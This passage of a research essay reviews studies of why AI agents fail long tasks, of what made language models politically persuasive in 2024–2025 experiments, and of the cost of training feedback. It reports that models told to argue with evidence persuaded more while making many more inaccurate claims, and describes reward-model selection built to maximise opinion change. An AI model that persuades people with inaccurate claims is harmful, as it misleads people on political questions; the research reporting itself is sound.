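Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions behind p^t with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "chair" is 40 and "plant" is −15, the total goes from 0 to 40 to 25.

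All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent per step would produce that result, but a nearly perfect model that kept its initial accuracy should last much longer, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen along the way.

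The task was hard partly because it combined two operations. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which used models from the same Qwen3 family, a written counter kept working where the running sum had failed. The counter only required adding one at each step.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled what share were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

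Larger models were less affected by length but not by errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the researchers added mistakes to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

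*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a particularly clear version of the effect in six small models that use software tools. After a command failed, the models became more likely to issue it again, even though the transcript now included the error message. Their single most likely output matched the failed command exactly in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the transcript, regardless of the message that followed it. This may explain some of the loops seen in GPT-4 agents in 2023, although those models were much larger.

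### What reasoning models changed

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to reason before answering, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They may also have relied less on earlier turns, because the setup removed their previous reasoning and their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers.

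Other remedies worked less well. Asking models to check the running total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up their context and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped an ordinary model, but only because a running sum needs no information from earlier turns. Doing the same in a software project would cause problems, because the agent would forget earlier work it still needed.

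In another test, the researchers gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six words. Reasoning models handled much longer lists. The last column shows the constant step accuracy that would produce each result, calculated by applying the simple formula in reverse.

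| Model | Longest list | Implied step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814 |

GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Adding numbers is an artificial test, since a spreadsheet does it without error and an agent with tools could write a program to do it. Sinha and colleagues consider doing well on it necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

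Reasoning may not prevent self-conditioning in other tasks. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in their context. Performance fell by 10 to 20 percent, and new answers tended to repeat the structure of the old mistakes. Telling the models that the earlier attempts were wrong did not remove the effect. A failed solution to a hard problem may be more misleading than a wrong total, because it contains a line of reasoning that the model can follow again.

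### Recovering from the first mistake

The formula also assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. In real work, agents can repair mistakes, so it matters how often they do. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step was correct.

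*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to sort every mistake in a set of failed runs into 88 categories. The agents rarely caught and corrected their first mistake. Many later errors, such as invalid commands and repeated actions, resulted from something that had gone wrong several steps earlier. But the sample left out any run in which the agent corrected its first mistake and went on to succeed, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover overall.

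Recovery also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that picked the best-looking next step rarely recovered from an early wrong turn, even in environments with fixed rules and no randomness. Agents that first compared where different actions would lead consistently recovered. Making that comparison is easier when the agent can predict what its actions will do, which it often can't on an unfamiliar website.

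Models need more than examples of corrections to learn to recover from errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into worked solutions and trained models to notice and correct them. This brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. Sometimes a model noticed its own error and then repeated it. The artificial mistakes differed from those the models made themselves, which suggests that developers can't make up for the absence of errors in pretraining text by adding just any errors. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own attempts.

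Newer models still do worse as steps accumulate, though to different degrees. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models write code for simulated three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. When the same model used Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding-agent program, its performance was fairly stable. We could not predict this difference by assuming that each model has a fixed accuracy per step, because the software around a model can affect how often it makes mistakes or how well it repairs them.

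### Ord's half-life

Researchers seldom know how many necessary steps a real task contains, so Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measured a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he reanalyzed the results of Kwa and colleagues using survival analysis, the mathematics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given success so far. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time.

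A constant hazard rate gives each agent a half-life. An agent with a half-life of eight hours has a 50 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 25 percent chance of completing a 16-hour one, because it has to succeed twice in a row. This is p^t with human working time in place of steps. Under this model, the 80 percent horizon should be 32 percent as long as the 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25 percent. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

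Human results fit a constant hazard rate less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant hazard rate would give a success rate of 0.5^8, or 0.4 percent. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent, but his rule that doubling the length squares the probability leads to the lower figure.) The actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different abilities.

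In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data, the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the curve becomes

P(success) = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k = 1 but declines when k is below 1, which means an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 4, 2026), where he puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed under each value.

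| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84 | 74 | 66 |
| The horizon | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Four times the horizon | 6 | 20 | 31 |

For the last row, the agents' figure is 0.5^(4^0.6) = 0.5^2.30 = 0.20. A declining hazard therefore gives better results than a constant one on long tasks, but worse results on short ones. A person with the same horizon as an agent would still do better on very long tasks.

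The exact figures are uncertain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9, and a k of 0.9 would put success at four times the horizon at only 9 percent. METR fits a different curve, the logistic, in which the odds of failure rise by a constant factor with each doubling of task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which implies a success rate of 23 percent at four times the horizon:

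1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.6 × 2)) = 0.23

This is close to the Weibull figure for k = 0.6. The curves differ much more at high reliability. Under a constant hazard, an agent with an eight-hour horizon could do seven-minute tasks with 99 percent reliability. With k = 0.6, it could reach that reliability only on tasks of about 25 seconds or less. Ord notes that the logistic curve fits the available data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. Nobody yet knows which curve is right, and much useful work requires 99 percent reliability.

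### When tasks differ in difficulty

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that the data can't support reading a declining hazard rate as a sign that agents settle into a task or get better at fixing mistakes as they go, because the same curve would appear if some tasks were harder than others. Ord had raised this possibility himself in a footnote in 2025.

Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10 percent risk of failure in every hour and the other half carry a 60 percent risk. Neither risk ever changes:

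| Hour | Still succeeding at the end (%) | Apparent risk during the hour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 35 |
| 2 | 49 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 18 |
| 4 | 34 | 14 |

The apparent risk falls from 35 to 14 percent because the agent soon fails the hard tasks and most of the remaining ones are easy, even though the agent hasn't improved. Running the same agent on the same task many times can distinguish this effect from real improvement, because the task's difficulty stays fixed.

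Some repeated runs show that tasks vary greatly in how hard they are for an agent. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave each agent three attempts at every task. In one group of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 75.2 percent all three times and 91.3 percent at least once, so it failed the other 8.7 percent every time. Its overall success rate must have been between 81 and 86 percent. At that rate, if every task had been equally hard, it would have failed fewer than 1 percent of them all three times. Most failures therefore came from tasks that were too hard for it rather than from random slips. But its results on the remaining 16.1 percent varied between attempts, so chance also played a part.

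Averaging over different tasks or models also complicates attempts to show that agents do worse than p^t, the success rate that independent errors would predict. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) ran ten models through more than 23,000 attempts and concluded that their reliability decays faster than this. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 75.8 percent of short tasks but only 22.2 percent of tasks four times as long, compared with a predicted 33 percent (0.758^4). That is consistent with one mistake leading to others. However, the average for all ten models fell from 76.3 to only 50.5 percent, while the same calculation predicts 34 percent. Averaging strong and weak models makes the decline look gentler, as averaging easy and hard tasks does, but the figures still don't show that reliability decays faster than predicted across all the models.

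The calculation need not assume that steps succeed or fail independently. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec multiplies the probabilities that the model does each step well enough, given that it did all the earlier ones well enough. This is always valid if every step is necessary, and it allows the risk of failure to rise or fall during the task. A version he fitted to METR's results explained patterns in how different models' successes were correlated, which METR's curve did not capture. It did not explain why certain groups of tasks tended to succeed or fail together, so tasks evidently share something besides length that it doesn't identify.

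### Other reasons long tasks are hard

Longer tasks may be harder for models because they require more judgment. A programmer can write a ten-line function and see at once whether it works. In an eight-hour project, the programmer has to decide how to organize the code and which of several reasonable designs to try first, and there may be no test that identifies the best choice. A month's work may also involve finding out what a client wants. If models make these judgments poorly, they will fail long tasks even when they execute every step perfectly.

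Long tasks may also need more specialized knowledge. People who design these tests try to avoid long tasks that are just strings of short ones, and many of the longest tasks in METR's collection involve cryptography or machine learning. Lack of knowledge probably isn't the main problem on those tasks, because models know a lot about both fields. It could matter more in a company with unpublished procedures.

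A third difficulty is managing time and other resources. Someone can write a short script without planning their time, but to get the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, they have to divide up limited computing time, notice when an approach has stopped working and leave enough time to try another. Models often misjudge how long their work takes and persist with a failing method. Self-conditioning could cause some of that persistence, as could the lack of a plan for when to stop.

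The failures in *Claw-Eval* suggest that no single explanation is enough. In the 648 cases where a model failed a task in all three attempts, the most common problem, at 21.9 percent, was acting on an assumption without reading the supplied data. Four other kinds of failure each accounted for more than 14 percent. Skipping the data is a poor decision about how to work, and compounding small random errors does not describe it very well.

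These difficulties matter less in a nine-minute political conversation. The model doesn't have to manage its time, and the facts it needs are mostly public. It needs some judgment to choose a good argument, but a poor choice usually does little harm to its case.

An experiment could separate accumulated errors from these other difficulties. Researchers would measure how often an agent completes each of eight one-hour tasks separately, then have it do all eight in a row in one record. If its rate of completing all eight matched the product of the separate rates, independent errors would explain the decline. A lower rate would point to self-conditioning or to the length of the record. Researchers would then give the agent ordinary eight-hour projects. If it did much worse on those than on the eight short tasks in a row, the difference would have to come from something other than the number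 of steps, such as judgment, knowledge or planning.

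## What made models persuasive in the experiments of 2024 and 2025

In many early experiments on persuasion by language models, participants read a single short message written by a model, could not reply to it, and then rated an opinion. The *Levers of Political Persuasion* study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, builds on several of these experiments. A 2024 paper by some of the same researchers had found that each increase in model size added less persuasion than the one before. Some researchers thought that tailoring a message to its reader would make it much more persuasive, while others found little or no effect. Early systems were no more persuasive than people on average, according to the 2026 paper on expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues.

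The *Levers* study tested conversations instead of single messages, but kept a few messages for comparison. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 3 points more. The gain from conversation was slightly larger for GPT-4.5. A month later, the effect of GPT-4o's message was 3.0 points and that of its conversation was 3.2, so almost all the gain from conversation had disappeared. The lasting effect may therefore have depended more on what the model told people than on the exchange itself.

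### How the study worked

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They counted 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 separate people, because some took part more than once. Participants held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political positions. Ten positions came from YouGov opinion polls. The researchers compiled the others from YouGov's list of topics and from suggestions by GPT-4o, which they had asked for equal numbers of liberal and conservative positions. The study appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and later in the journal *Science*, as the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) announced that December. The main figures hardly changed between versions.

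The control group had no persuasive conversation. For the conversations themselves, the researchers assigned several features at random:

- which model the participant talked to
- which of eight persuasion strategies the model had instructions to use
- whether the model received information about the participant
- whether the model had extra training or help aimed at persuasion

Because of the random assignment, a difference between two of these groups is good evidence of cause and effect. But two of the study's best-known results are only correlations. One is the trend with model size, since size can't be randomly assigned and large models differ from small ones in other ways. The other is the link between persuasion and the number of facts a model gave, since that number depended on the model's output and wasn't randomly assigned.

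The participants were paid volunteers recruited online and were not a representative sample of the United Kingdom. Weighting the main analysis to match the census on age, sex and education made almost no difference to the results.

### More pretraining

If pretraining teaches persuasion, models with more of it should persuade better. Across 17 models, persuasive effect was 1.59 points higher for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute (the number of arithmetic operations used). But companies train their models differently after pretraining, which could hide or exaggerate its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore trained a set of open models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, none chosen for persuasion. Among these models, the effect was 1.83 points higher for each tenfold increase in compute.

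The smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, moved opinions by only 1.2 points. The largest, a Llama model with 405 billion, moved them by 8.7. It had used about 5,000 times as much compute, so the trend predicts a difference of

1.83 × log₁₀(5,000) = 6.8 points

The actual difference was 7.5. Since the models had the same later training, pretraining and size must account for most of this. But the larger models probably knew more facts, followed instructions better and wrote more coherently, and any of these could help in a political conversation. The result is therefore weak evidence that reading arguments in particular made them persuasive.

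The trend nearly disappeared among models that companies had post-trained themselves. Persuasion rose by an estimated 0.32 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a 95 percent interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This range includes both no effect and an effect as large as in the open models, so the study doesn't show that pretraining stops mattering at the frontier. The study included only a handful of such models, and the compute figures for several of them are outside estimates. By these estimates, xAI's Grok-3 had used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, yet it was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 9.05 points against 11.76. Something other than compute mattered more in that comparison.

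### What later training added

In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The gap was 3.15 points without the conversations in which the models had extra help with persuasion. By comparison, the researchers' own trend implies that a model with 100 times the compute of the best existing ones would gain only 3.19 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, because they believe the two versions are the same size. OpenAI has not published the sizes, but a smaller comparison in the paper's supplement doesn't depend on that assumption. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model moved opinions by 6.3 points after the researchers' standard chat training and by 8.7 points in the chat version its developer released. Both started from the same pretraining, so the difference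 of about 2.4 points came from the developer's later training.

Neither comparison shows which part of that training helped, so the researchers tried two ways of training for persuasion directly. One was to train Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other was to train a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. The table shows the shift in opinion for each combination, in percentage points.

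| Model | Neither | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

On average, the reward model added 2.32 points, while imitation added a statistically insignificant 0.26. With the reward model, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems this way. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small Llama still relied on a powerful model.

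The failure of imitation is surprising, since the imitated conversations were known to have worked. One possible reason is that some participants were easy to persuade. Their conversations would look successful even if the model had argued no better than usual, and the model would learn nothing from copying them. The reward model avoids this problem when it chooses between replies, because it can compare replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation.

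This contrast matters for the explanations based on training data. A model trained on editorials learns to imitate arguments, usually without any information about whether they worked. In this experiment, imitating even successful arguments did little, whereas predicting how listeners would react helped considerably. That makes human feedback a plausible source of persuasive skill. However, this reward model predicted changes of opinion, while the ones developers normally use predict which answer a rater will prefer. The experiment therefore shows that feedback on persuasion can make a model more persuasive, but not that ordinary training had provided such feedback.

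The reward model increased persuasion much less in models that companies had finished training themselves. It had no measurable effect on them in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write very similar replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The companies' own training may also have already taught the models to give the kind of reply that the reward model favored. The second explanation would support the idea that training on approval improves persuasion, but the two explanations are hard to separate because training on approval can also make replies more alike.

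### Knowing the listener

Personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points to the 8.5-point effect the models had without it. The researchers tried giving it to the model directly, including it in the imitation training, and giving it to the reward model, but no method added more than one point. The information included the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it, and in the later experiments also age, education, party and six other details.

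The effect is small but probably real, since the 95 percent interval, 0.22 to 0.64, excludes zero. It measures only the value of having this information in advance, because a model without it could still respond to the participant's replies. Responding to the individual may therefore still help, but the small effect makes it unlikely that detailed profiles of the listeners produced most of the persuasion.

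### Eight ways to argue

Instructions had a larger effect. In each conversation, the model received either a basic instruction to be as persuasive as it could or one of seven specific strategies. The table compares each strategy with the basic instruction, averaged over all three experiments. It also gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment, where the basic instruction produced 4.3.

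| Strategy | Difference in persuasion (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely from all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Point out that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

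Instructing models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, or by 27 percent. The comparison was randomized, so the instruction caused the increase. The models needed no further training to follow it, so they could already argue this way but didn't always do so.

The two strategies at the bottom of the table both ask the model to pay close attention to the listener. The last is a version of deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen at length before they argue. Field experiments have found that human canvassers can change minds this way. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such strategies may work less well for a machine, perhaps because people see it as less empathic. Their results cover only how these models carried out the strategies, so they do not show that the strategies are weak in general.

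### Claim density

The table suggests that people change their minds when a model gives them more information. To test this, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in every conversation, which they call information density (also known as claim density). For example, "Unemployment fell last year" would count as a claim, but "We all want a fairer country" would not.

Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77 (0.76 in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues). This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.99, partly because the comparison covered only eight instructions. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion, a more precise estimate with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38. Across all the experimental conditions, claim density explained 44 percent of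 the variation in persuasiveness, or 75 percent among the models that companies had finished training themselves.

The random assignment of instructions makes this stronger than an ordinary correlation, but it doesn't establish that the claims caused the persuasion. An instruction to use evidence might also make a model sound more confident or organize its argument better. The researchers never changed the number of claims while keeping the rest of the message the same.

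Their own results contain exceptions to the pattern. In the third experiment, models that pointed to other people's agreement made 12.0 claims on average, almost three times as many as under the basic instruction. At 0.30 points per claim, they should have been more persuasive by

0.30 × (12.0 − 4.3) = 2.3 points

They were 0.9 points less persuasive. A claim that most people support a policy may persuade less than a claim about what the policy would do. The reward model is another partial exception. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which should have made them about 0.35 points more persuasive, but they gained 2.32 points. It must have been selecting for something besides the number of claims.

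Extra claims may also bring diminishing returns. In the second conversation of the first experiment, asking for evidence added 6.4 claims and 2.65 points. In the third experiment, which used wordier models, it added 17.5 claims but only 2.81 points.

### More claims, more of them wrong

The next table shows the four models in the third experiment. The first number in each cell is for the other seven instructions combined, and the second is for the instruction to give facts and evidence. All figures include conversations that used the reward model.

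| Model | Claims | Persuasion (points) | Claims rated accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90 → 84 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82 → 72 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78 → 62 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73 → 45 |

Every model became more persuasive and less accurate when it was told to use evidence. Even under the other seven instructions, the newer GPT-4o made about three times as many claims as the older one. If each claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion, the additional claims would account for 1.9 of the newer version's 3.3-point lead. So OpenAI's later training may have made the model more persuasive largely by making it more informative, or at least more willing to state things as fact.

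Grok-3 made the most claims but was far from the most persuasive, so the number of claims is a poor guide when comparing different models. What a model says must matter too. Grok-3's claims were also the least accurate, but accuracy alone can't explain the ranking either, because the newer GPT-4o was less accurate than the older version and more persuasive.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in the study. Using one OpenAI model to check others is a concern, so the researchers had two professional fact-checkers assess 198 messages from GPT-4o. Their accuracy ratings correlated with the rating model's at 0.84, and their counts of claims at 0.87. Of all the claims, 81 percent scored above 50 out of 100 and were counted as accurate.

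These figures help to settle whether mistakes ruin an argument as they ruin a long computer task. With instructions to use evidence, the newer GPT-4o made around ten inaccurate claims per conversation and still moved opinions by 15.4 points. Suppose a listener had a one in three chance of catching each of these errors and stopped trusting the model after the first. The chance of missing all ten would be

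(2 ÷ 3)^10 = 0.017

Participants must have missed most of the errors or forgiven them, because otherwise hardly anyone would have been persuaded. Mistakes in these short conversations therefore did far less damage than they do to an agent, as the additive picture of persuasion requires.

After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones made a model more persuasive. When they told one Llama model to use made-up information, its persuasive effect fell by a statistically insignificant 0.73 points. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The inaccuracies more likely arose because a model generating many relevant claims runs out of those it can make reliably and starts to include doubtful ones.

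Combining the methods that worked made the pattern more extreme. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the language model, instruction, training and personal information used. These conversations moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. The large effect on opponents eases the worry that training on approval might produce arguments that please a neutral rater but fail with someone who holds the opposite view. But opponents also had more room to move on the scale, and all the participants had agreed to take part in a study, so it is unclear how many people would sit through a conversation with so many factual claims in ordinary life.

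### What training has to explain

These results suggest that language models persuade more through fast recall than through rhetorical skill. A model can respond to what a person just said with several relevant facts, or claims that sound like facts, within seconds. A human persuader may know some of the same facts but can't recall and write them nearly as quickly. Stories and moral appeals, which are closer to what people usually mean by rhetoric, did no better than the basic instruction.

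If that is right, explaining persuasive skill means explaining how models learned many facts about public issues and why they bring them up in conversation, rather than how they learned to manipulate people. Pretraining is the obvious explanation for what they know, whether the facts came from encyclopedias or opinion columns. Later training is a better explanation for why they bring the facts up, given how differently the two versions of GPT-4o behaved.

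Recall explains only a small part of the reward model's benefit, and it can't explain the difference between Grok-3 and GPT-4.5. Choosing a fact that answers a particular objection also takes some skill, which counting claims doesn't measure.

Persuasive skill carried over little to long tasks, partly because the two depend on different kinds of facts. Someone arguing for higher spending on trains can choose from many facts about fares, delays or pollution, most of which appear many times in the training text. An agent adding up a shop's sales needs to know how dates are written in a particular file, which it can learn only by opening the file.

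## What it costs to grade an argument and to grade a long task

A rater comparing two short answers only has to read them. But to train an agent to total a sales file, developers have to build a copy of the job, let the agent work through it and check the result. Without that feedback, an agent that misreads the dates will keep misreading them. If feedback on long work costs much more than feedback on conversation, the same budget buys less of it, which could help explain why models fell behind on long tasks.

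### The price of a comparison

In *Lecture 8* of his course on preference training, Lambert argues that judging is far easier than writing, because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could produce the better one. Judging is also quick. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who took between ten seconds and five minutes per comparison. Each comparison cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

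Harder material takes longer to grade. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters spent an average of 419 seconds choosing between two long answers to a difficult question. At $15 an hour, the average pay in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), that comes to $1.75. Code can be cheap to compare. In a pilot for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people could compare about 90 pairs of code samples an hour, which comes to €0.16 a pair at €14 an hour. That pace allows about 40 seconds a pair, which is enough to say which sample looks better but hardly enough to find out whether either one works.

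These figures leave out management and wasted work. Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at about $500,000, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches. But developers can reuse the judgments, because a reward model trained on them can score any number of new answers.

### The price of an attempt

Training an agent requires an environment (the software it acts in), tasks, and a grader for each task. Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few especially complex programming tasks cost $20,000. The environment may be a separate expense. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, a working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complex product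 such as Slack costs around $300,000, though one copy can support hundreds of tasks.

Then the agent has to attempt each task many times. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what this would soon cost, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at the $15 per million tokens that customers paid for xAI's Grok 4:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task

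Developers who use the task in five training runs spend an estimated $2,400 on computing. The estimate comes from three people who work at Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, and who conclude that developers should pay more for tasks, so it isn't disinterested. It also uses a retail price, and a developer's own costs may be lower.

On these assumptions, each attempt costs $7.50 in computing. The task's price, spread over all 320 attempts, adds $0.63 to $6.25 to each, for a total of roughly $8 to $14. That is about 12 to 140 times the price of a comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Attempts are also slow, since writing 500,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes almost an hour and a half.

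Nearly all of this money pays for the task and the attempt. Grading itself costs very little, because a computer can run a set of tests in seconds. In preference training, generating two 500-token answers costs about 1.5 cents at the same price per token.

### How much each result reveals

The value of a result also depends on how predictable it was. If an agent passes with probability p, the information in one pass-or-fail result, measured in bits, is its entropy:

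H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most 1 bit of information, which it does when passing and failing are equally likely. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates the information per attempt for groups of eight attempts. Each attempt gives 1 bit if four of the eight pass, 0.81 bits if two pass and 0.54 bits if one passes. At a success rate of 2 percent, an attempt gives only 0.14 bits, because the developers already knew that the agent would probably fail.

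Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate on a task of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2 percent success rate, all 64 attempts fail 27 percent of the time (0.98^64). Developers then get nothing for their $480, because the usual training method works by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task.

Human comparisons carry less than 1 bit too, because raters are inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons three days later, and they preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 cases. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability q each time. The two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong:

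q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, so q = 0.8

A report that is right 80 percent of the time carries 1 − H(0.2), or 0.28 bits, about the rater's real preference. Combining this with the costs gives a rough price for information:

| Signal | Cost | Bits | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison by a rater | $0.10–0.70 | 0.28 | 0.4–2.8 |
| One attempt, 50% success rate | $8–14 | 1 | 0.07–0.12 |
| One attempt, 2% success rate | $8–14 | 0.14 | 0.010–0.017 |

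Preference data appears to cost less per bit than test results, especially on tasks the agent can hardly do, though the figures come from unrelated projects. A comparison shows what somebody likes, while a passed test shows that a piece of work was finished. A developer who wants an agent that finishes its work may reasonably pay much more per bit for test results.

### Ord's argument about inefficiency

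Toby Ord, who also proposed the half-life model of agents' failures, made a similar calculation per token in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), where RL stands for reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but most tokens are fairly predictable from context, so Ord estimates that each provides about 3 bits for most of training.

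In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. Ord guesses that reasoning models of the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. On the long tasks that METR uses, an agent might write a million tokens. The model would then learn around a millionth as much per unit of computing as in pretraining, and the ratio gets worse as tasks get longer. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model practicing on month-long projects would get only one bit a month.

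Preference training also gives at most 1 bit per pair of answers. But if each answer is 500 tokens long, that is up to 1 bit per 1,000 tokens, a thousand times as much as in the million-token case. Short conversations therefore provide much more information per token than long tasks, even when both provide little.

Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others, and the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use. He reconciles the argument with the recent success of reasoning models by suggesting that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills. On this view, models should improve greatly at the tasks developers train them on and much less at others.

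### Few bits, well aimed

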